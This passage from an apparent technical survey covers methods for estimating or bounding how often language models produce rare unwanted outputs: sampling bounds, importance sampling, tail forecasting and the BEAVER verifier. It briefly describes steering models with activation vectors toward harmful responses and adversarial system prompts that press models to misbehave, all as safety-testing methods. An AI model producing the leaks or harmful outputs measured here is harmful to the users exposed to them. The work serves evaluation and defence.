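If Q(p) is at least q, the chance that none of n sampled responses has the property is at most (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 10⁻⁶, this bound falls to 5% at 2,995,731 samples. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below one in a million therefore takes about three million samples, none of which has the property.

Estimating a small probability takes far more samples than bounding it. According to Garcia-Patron, 3 ln(2/δ)/(ε²Q(p)) samples are enough to estimate the probability to within relative error ε. The table compares the two tasks at 95% confidence.

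| Probability q | Clean samples to show that Q(p) is below q | Samples to estimate Q(p) within 10% if it equals q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 11,067 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 1.1 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 1.1 billion |
| 2⁻⁵⁰ | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The middle column assumes that no sample contains a leak, which is unlikely unless the true leak probability is well below q. A model with a leak probability of one in two million meets a limit of one in a million, but it has only a 22% chance of producing three million samples without a leak. If its leak probability is one in ten million, that chance rises to 74%.

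The 1.1 billion samples are sufficient but not necessary. *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (Huber, 2022) gives a tighter analysis that reduces the number to about 740 million on average. Better statistics cannot reduce it much further. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) prove that any method that achieves a root-mean-square relative error of ε for every small probability needs about 1/(ε²Q(p)) samples, which is 100 million for 10% error and a probability of one in a million.

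These formulas contain the unknown Q(p), so Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross fixed the number of successes instead of the number of samples. As Huber explains, the wait for one success averages 1/Q(p) samples, with a standard deviation of about the same size. The average of k waits therefore has a relative error of roughly 1/√k or less, whatever Q(p) is. For 10% error at 99% confidence, a later version by Huber stops at the 661st success. It takes about 6,600 samples if the probability is 0.1 and 661 million if it is one in a million, and it never stops if the probability is zero.

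Wu and Hilton (2024) ran into these computational demands in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, with transformers of only one to four layers. They estimated how often a given token would come next under greedy decoding on random prompts. Their probabilities are therefore over prompts rather than over responses to one prompt, but the statistics are the same. They note that n samples cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰ if both are far below 1/n, because the token's count is almost always zero in either case.

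One study ran each model on 2³² prompts, about 4.3 billion, to get reference values for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ should still appear only about four times in that many runs, so its reference value has a typical error of nearly 50%. Importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, can sometimes avoid the need for so many samples.

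### Thresholds with and without a gap

Sampling can also answer threshold questions if Q(p) is known to be well away from the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and Q(p) is either at most 0.5% or at least 1.5%. We can then sample and check whether the observed fraction is above or below 1%. For a gap of g on each side, Hoeffding's inequality gives ln(1/δ)/(2g²) samples, since only an error in one direction can change the answer. With g = 0.5% and 95% confidence, that is 59,915 samples.

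Without a known gap between the probability and the cutoff, sampling cannot resolve the near-ties in Feng and Stiller's PP-completeness proof. For a formula with 50 variables, it would take more than 10³⁰ sampled responses to tell whether the probability is above or below the cutoff.

The gap also separates PP from BPP, the class of yes-or-no problems that randomised algorithms can solve efficiently. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* explains that the margin by which a BPP algorithm favours the right answer shrinks at most polynomially as the input grows, so repeating the algorithm and taking a majority vote gives a reliable answer.

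Allowing occasional mistakes does not make the problem much easier when there is no gap between the counts to be told apart. Chakraborty and colleagues consider a procedure that compares a formula's count with any given cutoff and is right with high probability. Repeating each comparison makes the chance of error negligible, so repeatedly halving the range of possible counts still finds the exact count. They conclude that this relaxation, common in statistical hypothesis testing, is essentially as hard as exact counting.

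A tester doesn't know beforehand how far Q(p) is from the threshold, but can keep sampling until the confidence interval, corrected for repeated looks, excludes the threshold. Sampling usually ends quickly when Q(p) is far from the threshold, but may never end if they are equal. A deployment rule can avoid this problem by using two limits, such as accepting below 0.5% and rejecting above 1.5%, and allowing either decision in between.

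### Conditional probabilities and Bayesian networks

Additive error is no longer easy to guarantee when the question is conditional on something later in the response. For example, one might ask how often responses that end with a dangerous command begin with a warning. Sampling responses and discarding those without such an ending is slow when the ending is rare.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate conditional probabilities in every Bayesian network to within any additive error below ½, unless P = NP. Answering 0.5 every time keeps the error to at most ½. According to Kwisthout, their result holds even when the condition involves a single variable and no variable has more than three parents. Huggins notes that randomised algorithms do no better unless NP is contained in RP.

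A small autoregressive model shows why. It first writes A or B with equal probability, then m random bits. After A, it writes a flag if the bits satisfy a formula. After B, it writes the flag with probability 2^(−m−10), whatever the bits are. If N assignments satisfy the formula, then

P(A | flag) = N / (N + 2⁻¹⁰)

This is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 0.999 otherwise, so an estimate within 0.49 would decide satisfiability. The unconditional probability of A is ½.

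Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, also found that fast approximation is possible, even with relative error, for a large class of networks that have no extreme conditional probabilities. Huggins explains that the probability of a variable taking a given value must not vary too much with the values of its parents. That probability can be tiny if it is similarly tiny whatever values the parents take.

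The algorithm is a variant of likelihood weighting, which fixes the observed variable at its observed value, samples the others, and weights each sample by the probability of that observation. If the largest possible weight is at most B times the smallest, a number of samples proportional to B/ε² gives relative error ε. With several observed variables the ratios multiply, so the method requires that only a few variables be observed.

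The same idea works for some questions about language models. Suppose a model's probability of answering "yes" is between 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻⁷ after every chain of thought it might write. By Chebyshev's inequality, averaging this probability over 1,125 sampled chains estimates Q(p) to within 10% at 95% confidence. Counting how often "yes" appears would take billions of samples to reach the same accuracy. But sampling alone cannot establish that the range holds for every chain. If one chain in a million made "yes" almost certain, the sample would probably miss it, and Q(p) would be several times higher than the estimate.

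Language models do not satisfy Dagum and Luby's condition in general. For example, a closing bracket can be almost certain after one prefix and almost impossible after another. Huggins summarizes the lesson for Bayesian networks as "determinism being the enemy", and a model that has learned grammar or arithmetic is nearly deterministic at many steps.

### Counting with an NP oracle

Relative approximation is hard, but probably not as hard as exact counting. In 1983 Larry Stockmeyer showed how to approximate counts within the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. In the later form that Trevisan proves, a randomised algorithm can approximate any #P count to within relative error ε in polynomial time if it has an NP oracle, a subroutine that solves any NP problem in one step. The number of leaking tapes in Feng and Stiller is a #P count, so the theorem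 applies to Q(p).

The algorithm cuts the set of leaking tapes down to a size that the oracle can check. It picks a random set of bit positions, then flips a coin to decide whether to keep the tapes with an even or an odd number of 1s in those positions. On average, this halves the number of leaking tapes.

To test whether roughly a million tapes leak, the algorithm applies 15 of these random conditions. If at least 2²¹ tapes leak, 64 or more should meet all 15 on average. If fewer than 2²⁰ leak, the average is below 32. The algorithm asks the oracle whether at least 48 leaking tapes meet all 15, which is an NP question because a list of 48 such tapes proves a "yes". The answer distinguishes these two cases correctly with probability at least ¾, and repeating the test makes it reliable. Testing each power of two this way gives the number of leaking tapes to within a factor of 2.

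Trevisan makes this estimate more precise by estimating a power of the original number. If N tapes leak, then N¹⁰ sequences of ten tapes, with repeats allowed, contain only leaking tapes. An estimate of N¹⁰ within a factor of 2 gives N within a factor of 2^(1/10), an error of about 7%. Longer sequences reduce the error further.

If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could replace the oracle, and relative approximation would be easy. By Toda's theorem, exact counting is at least as hard as every level of the polynomial hierarchy, whereas approximate counting can be done within the third level. *Improved separation between quantum and classical computers for sampling and functional tasks* (2024) proves that if oracles for exact and approximate counting were equally powerful, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists expect that the hierarchy does not collapse.

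Chakraborty and colleagues examine several existing relaxations of exact counting and find that only one, which allows relative error and a small chance of failure, can be solved efficiently with an NP oracle. The known algorithm that removes the chance of failure needs an oracle one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. They add another relaxation, a threshold test that distinguishes a count of at least c from one of at most c/4. For a fixed confidence level, this test needs a constant number of oracle calls, however many variables the formula has.

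An NP oracle would also help generate text under a constraint. Trevisan explains that, for problems such as SAT, a method for approximately counting solutions can be used to sample them approximately uniformly in polynomial time, and vice versa. In Pachet and Roy's setting, a generator with good relative estimates of the continuation probabilities could sample fixed-length lines from nearly the right distribution.

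SAT solvers can replace the oracle on many formulas. Chakraborty and colleagues report that approximate counters built on these solvers handle formulas with almost a million variables while keeping their guarantees. Encoding one forward pass through a dense billion-parameter model would take several billion variables.

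## Can rare outputs be estimated without waiting to sample them?

The probability of a rare output can often be estimated without waiting to sample it. A tester can draw responses from a distribution that makes the output common, then correct the estimate for the change. This sometimes takes a few hundred samples instead of a million. Other methods extrapolate from the most extreme cases seen so far or calculate an estimate from the model's weights. All of these methods rely on assumptions that plain sampling does not need, and if an assumption is wrong, the resulting estimate can look just as precise as a correct one.

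### Importance sampling

Suppose we want Q(p) but draw outputs from a different distribution, the proposal, which gives output x the probability q(x). Let h(x) be 1 if x has the property and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q(x) leaves the total unchanged:

Q(p) = Σ P(x | p) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x | p) / q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from the proposal, where an output with the property counts as its weight, P(x | p)/q(x), and any other output counts as 0. Importance sampling estimates this average by drawing n outputs from the proposal and averaging their values. If the proposal is also an autoregressive model, each weight is easy to compute, because both probabilities are products of token probabilities. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is Q(p), as long as the proposal can produce every output that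 has the property and that the model can produce.

For example, suppose a model leaks a password in one of every 10,000 responses. It writes the password in plain text with probability 0.00002 and in an encoded form with probability 0.00008. The table shows two proposals.

| Response | Model | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0.9999 | 0.5 | counts as 0 | 0.5 | counts as 0 |
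| Plain text | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.499 | 0.00004 |
| Encoded | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.08 |

With the good proposal, half the samples count as 0.0002 and half as 0, so the average is 0.0001, the true probability. A hundred samples give a standard error of 10% of that value, while plain sampling would need about a million for the same precision.

The poor proposal is unbiased too, but 90% of runs of 100 samples contain no encoded leak. These runs give an estimate of about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value, yet the error estimated from the spread of their samples is only 10%. A run with one encoded leak gives about 0.0008, which is eight times too high. The errors cancel over many runs, but a tester usually has only one. If the proposal never produced encoded leaks, even an unlimited number of samples would give 0.00002.

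The ideal proposal is the model's own distribution restricted to outputs that have the property. Every weight then equals Q(p), so a single sample gives the exact answer. But computing that weight requires Q(p), and for Pachet and Roy's model, drawing that sample means finding a satisfying assignment. Unless NP = RP, no fast method can produce a near-ideal proposal for every model. If a method kept the weights to at most 100 times Q(p), for example, at least one sample in 100 would on average have the property whenever any output did, so the method would solve SAT. Practical proposals therefore have to use specific features of the model or property.

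### Queries about when a token appears

Boyd and colleagues build proposals for questions such as "does A come before B?" and "does B appear within K steps?" Their method requires a list of the tokens allowed at each position. It runs the original model, removes the disallowed tokens at each step and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. A sample's weight is the product of the total probabilities that the model gave to the allowed tokens at each step.

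To estimate the probability that B first appears as the third token, the proposal distribution excludes B from the first two positions and forces it in the third. If the model would have given B probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 along the sampled path, the sample's importance weight is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. The probability that B appears within K tokens is one minus the probability of avoiding B for K tokens. The probability that A appears before B is a sum over the possible positions of the first A, where both tokens are excluded from all earlier positions. This sum is infinite, so stopping it at K tokens gives a lower bound.

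They also tried beam search, which extends a set of high-probability beginnings one token at a time. Adding up the probabilities of the distinct sequences it finds gives another lower bound. Standard beam search keeps a fixed number of beginnings, whereas their version keeps enough to cover a chosen share of the probability. In tests on three datasets of user behaviour and two of language, importance sampling and beam search both did better than plain sampling, and a hybrid of the two did better still. They also estimated when a sentence from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would end, up to 30 tokens ahead. For the same computation, importance sampling had a sixth of the variance of plain sampling.

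This proposal can produce every allowed sequence that the model can, so it cannot miss a region, and no weight exceeds 1. But it may save no work over plain sampling. If we ask whether Pachet and Roy's model stops at token m + 1, the first m tokens are unrestricted (apart from the end-of-sequence token, which the model never writes there anyway). The proposal therefore draws random assignments just as the model does, and each gets a weight of 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise.

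### Steering a model towards harmful responses

Harmfulness cannot be defined by a list of allowed tokens, because a judge has to read the whole response to assess it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead make an unsafe version of the model and use it as the proposal distribution.

They first showed that checking a single response per request can miss harmful outputs. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, gave harmful responses to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

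To make the unsafe version, they average the model's internal activations over a set of unsafe examples and over a set of safe ones, then add a multiple of the difference during generation. If they add too little, harmful responses stay rare, but if they add too much, the steered model produces responses that the original would hardly ever write, and these get tiny weights. To avoid this, they also blend the two models' next-token probabilities, or let the original model take over after the first few tokens. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests.

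Estimates from 1,000 samples drawn from the tuned proposal generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples. Across tests of harmful responses, sycophancy and hallucination, the method reportedly needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison excludes requests for which 10,000 plain samples produced no harmful response, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000.

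The method also reports much smaller values. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4, another open-weight model, was 5 × 10⁻¹², while a paraphrase gave 0.0015. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate on the original request was exactly zero, which cannot be right for a model that gives every text a positive probability. The tiny nonzero values may be accurate, or they may be too low because the original model can produce kinds of harmful output that the steered model rarely produces.

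Blending guarantees that the proposal can produce every response, but doesn't keep the weights small. If the two models are blended equally at every token, a 200-token response can have a weight of up to 2²⁰⁰. Choosing between the models with one coin flip per response would cap the weights at 2. Half the samples would then come from the original model, so the estimate could never be much worse than plain sampling.

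In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimate, without a second model, how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They sample from a distribution that favors such text by multiplying each completion's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reading difficulty. To do this, they repeatedly cut the current completion, generate a new ending, and accept or reject the change by a rule that produces this distribution in the long run. They then combine runs with factors of different strengths to recover the original probabilities.

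This assumes the runs are long enough to reach every important kind of completion. If hard-to-read texts fall into two very different groups and a run stays in one, the estimate omits the other, much as the poor proposal omitted encoded leaks.

### Rare outputs over random prompts

Wu and Hilton randomize only the prompt and take the most likely next token as the output, so the difficulty comes from the number of possible prompts rather than from a sum over outputs.

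"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" calls the problem low probability estimation and tests methods for it on eight kinds of prompt, each 21 to 34 tokens long. The prompts consist of hexadecimal characters, capitalised names from Python code, Python code that starts with "if", Python code that ends with a colon, shouted capital letters, English words, Spanish words, or lists of the form "A for …, R for …". Apart from fixed parts such as the "if", every token is drawn independently. For each kind of prompt and each of three transformers, the targets were up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as measured in reference runs on 2³² prompts. Each method could make about 65,536 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

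Two of their methods use importance sampling over prompts. The first uses gradients to find which tokens in each position tend to raise the target's score, and samples those tokens more often. It picks the token in each position independently, so it can miss a target that scores highest only when, for example, the last two tokens match. The second, based on the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts that give the target a high score. They adapted its steps from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks.

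The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or scores on random prompts and estimates the target's probability from the tail, without having to find a prompt that triggers the target. Quadratic logit decomposition splits each final activation vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. If the two parts are independent, any first part can be paired with any remainder, so 65,536 vectors give 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the fraction of combinations in which the target would have the highest score. The simpler Gaussian method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

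The table gives each method's average loss over the eight kinds of prompt. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate nearly four times too low or about eleven times too high.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
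| Gaussian score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods at every model size. The random walk did best on the largest model, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there.

Importance sampling depends on finding prompts that trigger the target output, and if the search finds none, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives its probability without a search. Quadratic logit decomposition relies on an independence assumption instead. With many more samples, its loss fell but levelled off above that of importance sampling, which suggests that the assumption introduces an error more data cannot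 remove.

The ranking relies on known probabilities that a tester facing a new model would not have. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, remove the adjustment and use a loss that stays finite at zero. On the same benchmark, the importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest targets, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate.

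Parulekar and Liu add a method called multilevel splitting. To estimate a probability of 10⁻⁸, for example, one could start with a population of activation vectors, keep the tenth that come closest to producing the target output, replace the rest with varied copies of those kept, and repeat. Eight rounds reach 10⁻⁸ because each keeps a tenth. They draw the initial vectors from a distribution fitted to real activations, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the fit. Some estimates for hexadecimal prompts were far too low because the tail of the fitted distribution was wrong. The method can also generate activation vectors that no actual prompt produces.

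The best method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because of its upward bias. That bias may suit a cautious safety test, but it is not guaranteed to hold for another model, and Parulekar and Liu do not present their own estimates as certified bounds either.

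### Extrapolating to more prompts

A developer may be able to test only a thousand prompts before releasing a model that will receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the worst of the tested prompts to forecast how bad the worst of the later ones will be. For each tested prompt, they measure the probability P that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert P into a score, −ln(−ln P), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of tested prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the highest P to expect in a larger set of prompts.

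On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the worst probability by the same factor. If the worst of 100 prompts has probability 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻²·⁵, or about 0.003, for a million.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to compute. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 34% of the forecasts of the worst prompt were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

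The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, that the ten highest scores already lie in the tail, and that the tail has a Gumbel shape, which makes the line straight. If one prompt in a million contains a phrase that triggers the behaviour, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it, and the line will not account for it. The first assumption fails when users adapt their prompts to get around the model's defences.

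Small errors in the tail's shape matter too. The tail index, which measures that shape, is zero for a Gumbel tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for one with an upper limit. In the example above, if the slope at 1,000 prompts stays the same, an index of 0.1 raises the forecast for a million prompts from 0.003 to 0.019, and an index of −0.1 lowers it to 0.0006.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how hard it is to measure the tail index accurately. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, only 100 of which had scores above the threshold, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the tail index of its toxicity scores by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009, even though the pilot data had passed a standard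 goodness-of-fit test. Zhou also found that some apparently heavy tails, with an index of about 0.9 to 1.2, arose because the scores had a maximum of 1. A transformation that removed the maximum brought the index close to zero. Jones and colleagues assume that the index is zero instead of estimating it, which makes their forecasts vary less but also makes them wrong if the assumption is false.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model to reduce errors in the line's forecasts on rarer tasks. It uses the gradient of a task's score only when following it would also lower the risk on that task. The forecasts may still be wrong on tasks unlike those used in training.

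### Estimating from the weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output without running any samples through it. The method applies to multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a fixed non-linear function, and assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve. It starts with the mean and covariance of the input and calculates how each layer changes them. It can also track higher-order cumulants, statistics that describe how a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants usually improves the estimate but takes more computation.

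For networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial non-linear functions, the best version of the method is provably faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, once the required error is small enough. The advantage is largest for rare events. In tests on networks of width 256, the method estimated how often an output exceeds a threshold, using as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities of around 2 × 10⁻⁶, where that many samples would almost always give an estimate of zero.

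The method relies on the assumption that the cumulants it leaves out are small, which holds on average over random weights when the network is wide compared with its depth. With eight hidden layers instead of four, tracking more cumulants made the method worse than sampling. Training could break the assumption more seriously, because it selects weights that work together. A network that has learned to respond to one exact input pattern could have nearly the same low-order statistics as one that has not.

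Wu and colleagues therefore expect that estimates for trained networks will need information about how training selected the weights. They conjecture that, with this information, analyzing the weights can match any other estimation method, including sampling. This is consistent with the hardness theorems, since sampling also fails on the worst cases those theorems describe. But the conjecture is unproved, and the method has guarantees only for random multilayer perceptrons, not for trained transformers.

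## What do guaranteed upper and lower bounds cost?

For responses of a few dozen tokens, a program can compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on Q(p) in 15 to a few thousand forward passes. It follows the model's most probable outputs, tests the ones that finish, and counts everything else as unknown. The bounds need none of the assumptions behind the estimates in the previous section, but they stay far apart if the model spreads its probability over many different outputs. In that case, plain sampling gives a much more precise answer, with a small chance of error.

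### How BEAVER builds an interval

Wadhwa and colleagues designed BEAVER to search a tree of prefixes. The root is the empty response, each branch adds one token, and a prefix's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path. Q(p) here is the probability that the response passes the test. BEAVER repeats these steps:

1. Pick the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
2. If that leaf is a complete response, run the test on it and record a pass or a fail. This takes no forward pass.
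3. If the response is unfinished, run one forward pass and add a leaf for every possible next token, including the end-of-sequence token.

The lower bound is the total probability of the responses that have passed. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed.

Suppose the first token is A, B or C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After A, the response ends with probability 0.9 and passes the test. After B, it ends with probability 0.5 and fails; otherwise it continues with one of two equally likely tokens.

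| Forward pass | Prefix expanded | Newly resolved | Interval for Q(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | nothing | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | A | pass: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.54 to 1 |
| 3 | B | fail: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.54 to 0.85 |

The interval's width, 0.31, is the total probability of the unresolved leaves: 0.06 for the other continuations of A, 0.15 for those of B, and 0.1 for C.

The bounds are certain because every possible response is either one that BEAVER has tested or a continuation of exactly one unresolved leaf. Provided that generation always ends, the continuations of a leaf have the same total probability as the leaf. The lower bound is the value of Q(p) if all continuations of unresolved leaves fail, and the upper bound is its value if none do. The bounds hold after every pass, so a tester can stop as soon as they can answer the question from the interval. If the rule is to reject any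 prompt with Q(p) below 0.9, three passes are enough here.

Under some tests, a response that has already failed cannot pass however it continues. If a test forbids slurs, for example, BEAVER can reject a whole branch as soon as a slur appears. To save memory, it also drops very improbable tokens at each step and adds their probability to the upper bound. The bounds stay valid, but the interval between them can never be narrower than the dropped probability, which averaged about 0.02 per prompt in experiments with 32-token responses.

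### How many passes a tolerance takes

BEAVER normally runs until every unresolved leaf has a probability of at most ε, a chosen tolerance. The example shows its result for ε = 0.1. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that expanding the most probable leaf first reaches any tolerance in the fewest possible forward passes, among methods that start from the empty response and expand one prefix per pass. Any such method has to expand every unfinished prefix with a probability above ε. Since a prefix is always at least as probable as its continuations, BEAVER expands all of these before any less probable prefix, and then it stops.

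If responses have at most L tokens, there are fewer than L/ε such prefixes. Each response has at most one prefix of a given length, so the probabilities of all prefixes of that length add up to at most 1, and fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. An unfinished prefix has between 0 and L − 1 tokens, which makes L possible lengths. For 32-token responses and a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 passes, whatever the size of the vocabulary or the model.

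The theorem concerns the tolerance, and another order can sometimes narrow the interval faster. Suppose A has probability 0.51 and always leads to the same 30 further tokens, while B has probability 0.49 and ends the response at once. BEAVER follows A to its end before processing B, although one pass on B would have resolved nearly half the probability. A verifier cannot determine this in advance.

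In tests on two models, choosing leaves at random in proportion to their probability took 1.4 to 2.4 times as many passes to reach the same tolerance. A rule that favours branches near known violations took 1.3 to 1.7 times as many. The extra passes had some value because they went to leaves below the tolerance. For one model, the second rule certified 73 code prompts as safe, while BEAVER certified 54.

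### Why the interval can stay wide

A limit of L/ε passes is compatible with the #P-hardness of Q(p) because a small tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved leaf but not the number of leaves.

A model that writes 32 tokens, each chosen by a fair coin flip, gives every prefix of d tokens a probability of 2⁻ᵈ. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER expands every prefix of up to nine tokens, which takes 1,023 passes. It then stops with 1,024 unresolved leaves, each with a probability just under 0.001. No response has finished, so the interval is still 0 to 1. Narrowing it to a width of 0.01 would take more than four billion passes, because BEAVER would have to finish and test 99% of the 2³² outputs. Pachet and Roy's model also begins with a row of random bits, so BEAVER would have the same problem with it.

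This spread doesn't affect sampling. Estimating any Q(p) to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 samples, or about 590,000 passes here, whereas the four billion passes remove the 5% chance of error.

Trained models fall somewhere between this example and a model that always writes the same thing. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how varied a model's output is by its branching factor B. The model is as unpredictable as one that chooses uniformly among B tokens at each step, so there are effectively about Bᴺ possible responses of N tokens. In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant cut B by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. The drop could be larger at the start of a response, for example from 12 to 1.2.

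If B stayed at 1.2, a 32-token response would have about 340 effective alternatives, which BEAVER could handle easily, but a 200-token response would have about 7 × 10¹⁵. Yang and colleagues found that B usually falls as a response gets longer, so the real growth is slower. However, they measured B after discarding the least likely tokens at each step, up to 10% of the probability, and a certified interval has to account for those tokens too.

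### Tests on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts for each of three tasks, and each prompt combined a request from a safety benchmark with a system prompt that pressed the model to misbehave.

In the privacy task, the prompt listed five names with their email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of company emails, and the model had to supply the address for another name. A response of up to 16 tokens failed if it contained any of 3,294 Enron addresses. In the code task, the model continued a C or C++ file from just before a line that the benchmark labels insecure, and pattern-matching rules checked the result. In the toxicity task, the model continued a provocative text, and the response failed if the Detoxify classifier scored any prefix of it at 0.5 or more. Responses in the code and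 toxicity tasks had up to 32 tokens.

BEAVER labelled a prompt risky if the upper bound on Q(p) was below 0.9, safe if the lower bound was at least 0.9, and undecided otherwise. The privacy task used a tolerance of 0.01 and at most 500 passes per prompt, while the other tasks used a tolerance of 0.001 and at most 2,500 passes per prompt. The table gives the number of risky, safe and undecided prompts, in that order.

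| Model | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Across the five models, BEAVER left 6% of the privacy prompts, 21% of the toxicity prompts and 46% of the code prompts undecided. Privacy was by far the easiest task. The models usually put most of their probability on a few possible addresses, and an average of 15 to 26 passes per prompt was enough.

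A "safe" prompt in this table may still produce a violation one time in ten. BEAVER could not have certified a much stricter standard with these settings, because the dropped tokens alone left about 2% of the probability unresolved on the two longer tasks. Showing that the probability of a violation is below one in a million would require resolving almost the whole distribution, whereas sampling can show it at 95% confidence with three million responses, none containing a violation.

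Each prompt took about two minutes on the code and toxicity tasks, with 32 prompts running at once. All 300 prompts of a task finished in under 25 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, or two for the 70-billion-parameter model. On toxicity, the classifier took 73% of the time, which a count of forward passes would not show.

### Comparison with sampling

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sampling verifier that also gives guaranteed bounds. The sampling verifier draws complete responses and adds the exact probability of each new one to the total for acceptable or unacceptable responses. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the sampling verifier did, with 4.4 times fewer forward passes. On code, it proved 1.2 times as many risky with 1.5 times fewer forward passes. On privacy, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but the sampling verifier needed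 13 times as many forward passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

The shortcut for failed prefixes probably explains much of the large gap on toxicity. When a response turns toxic after five tokens, BEAVER can count the probability of every continuation at once, while the sampling verifier counts only the one full response it drew, which may have a tiny probability.

Ordinary statistical sampling would have been a much stronger baseline. On Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER used an average of 595 passes per toxicity prompt, enough to sample 18 full responses. If at least five of 18 responses are toxic, a standard binomial test shows with 95% confidence that the toxic probability exceeds 10%. BEAVER's bounds put that probability at 68% or more on average for these prompts, so 18 samples would probably have been enough to show that it exceeds 10% for most of them, though without the certainty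 BEAVER provides for each prompt.

Even this certainty holds only for the probabilities that the serving software returns. Those probabilities varied slightly between two identical runs on Qwen3-4B, so the runs gave different verdicts on three to six of the 300 prompts in a task.

### The price of a narrower interval

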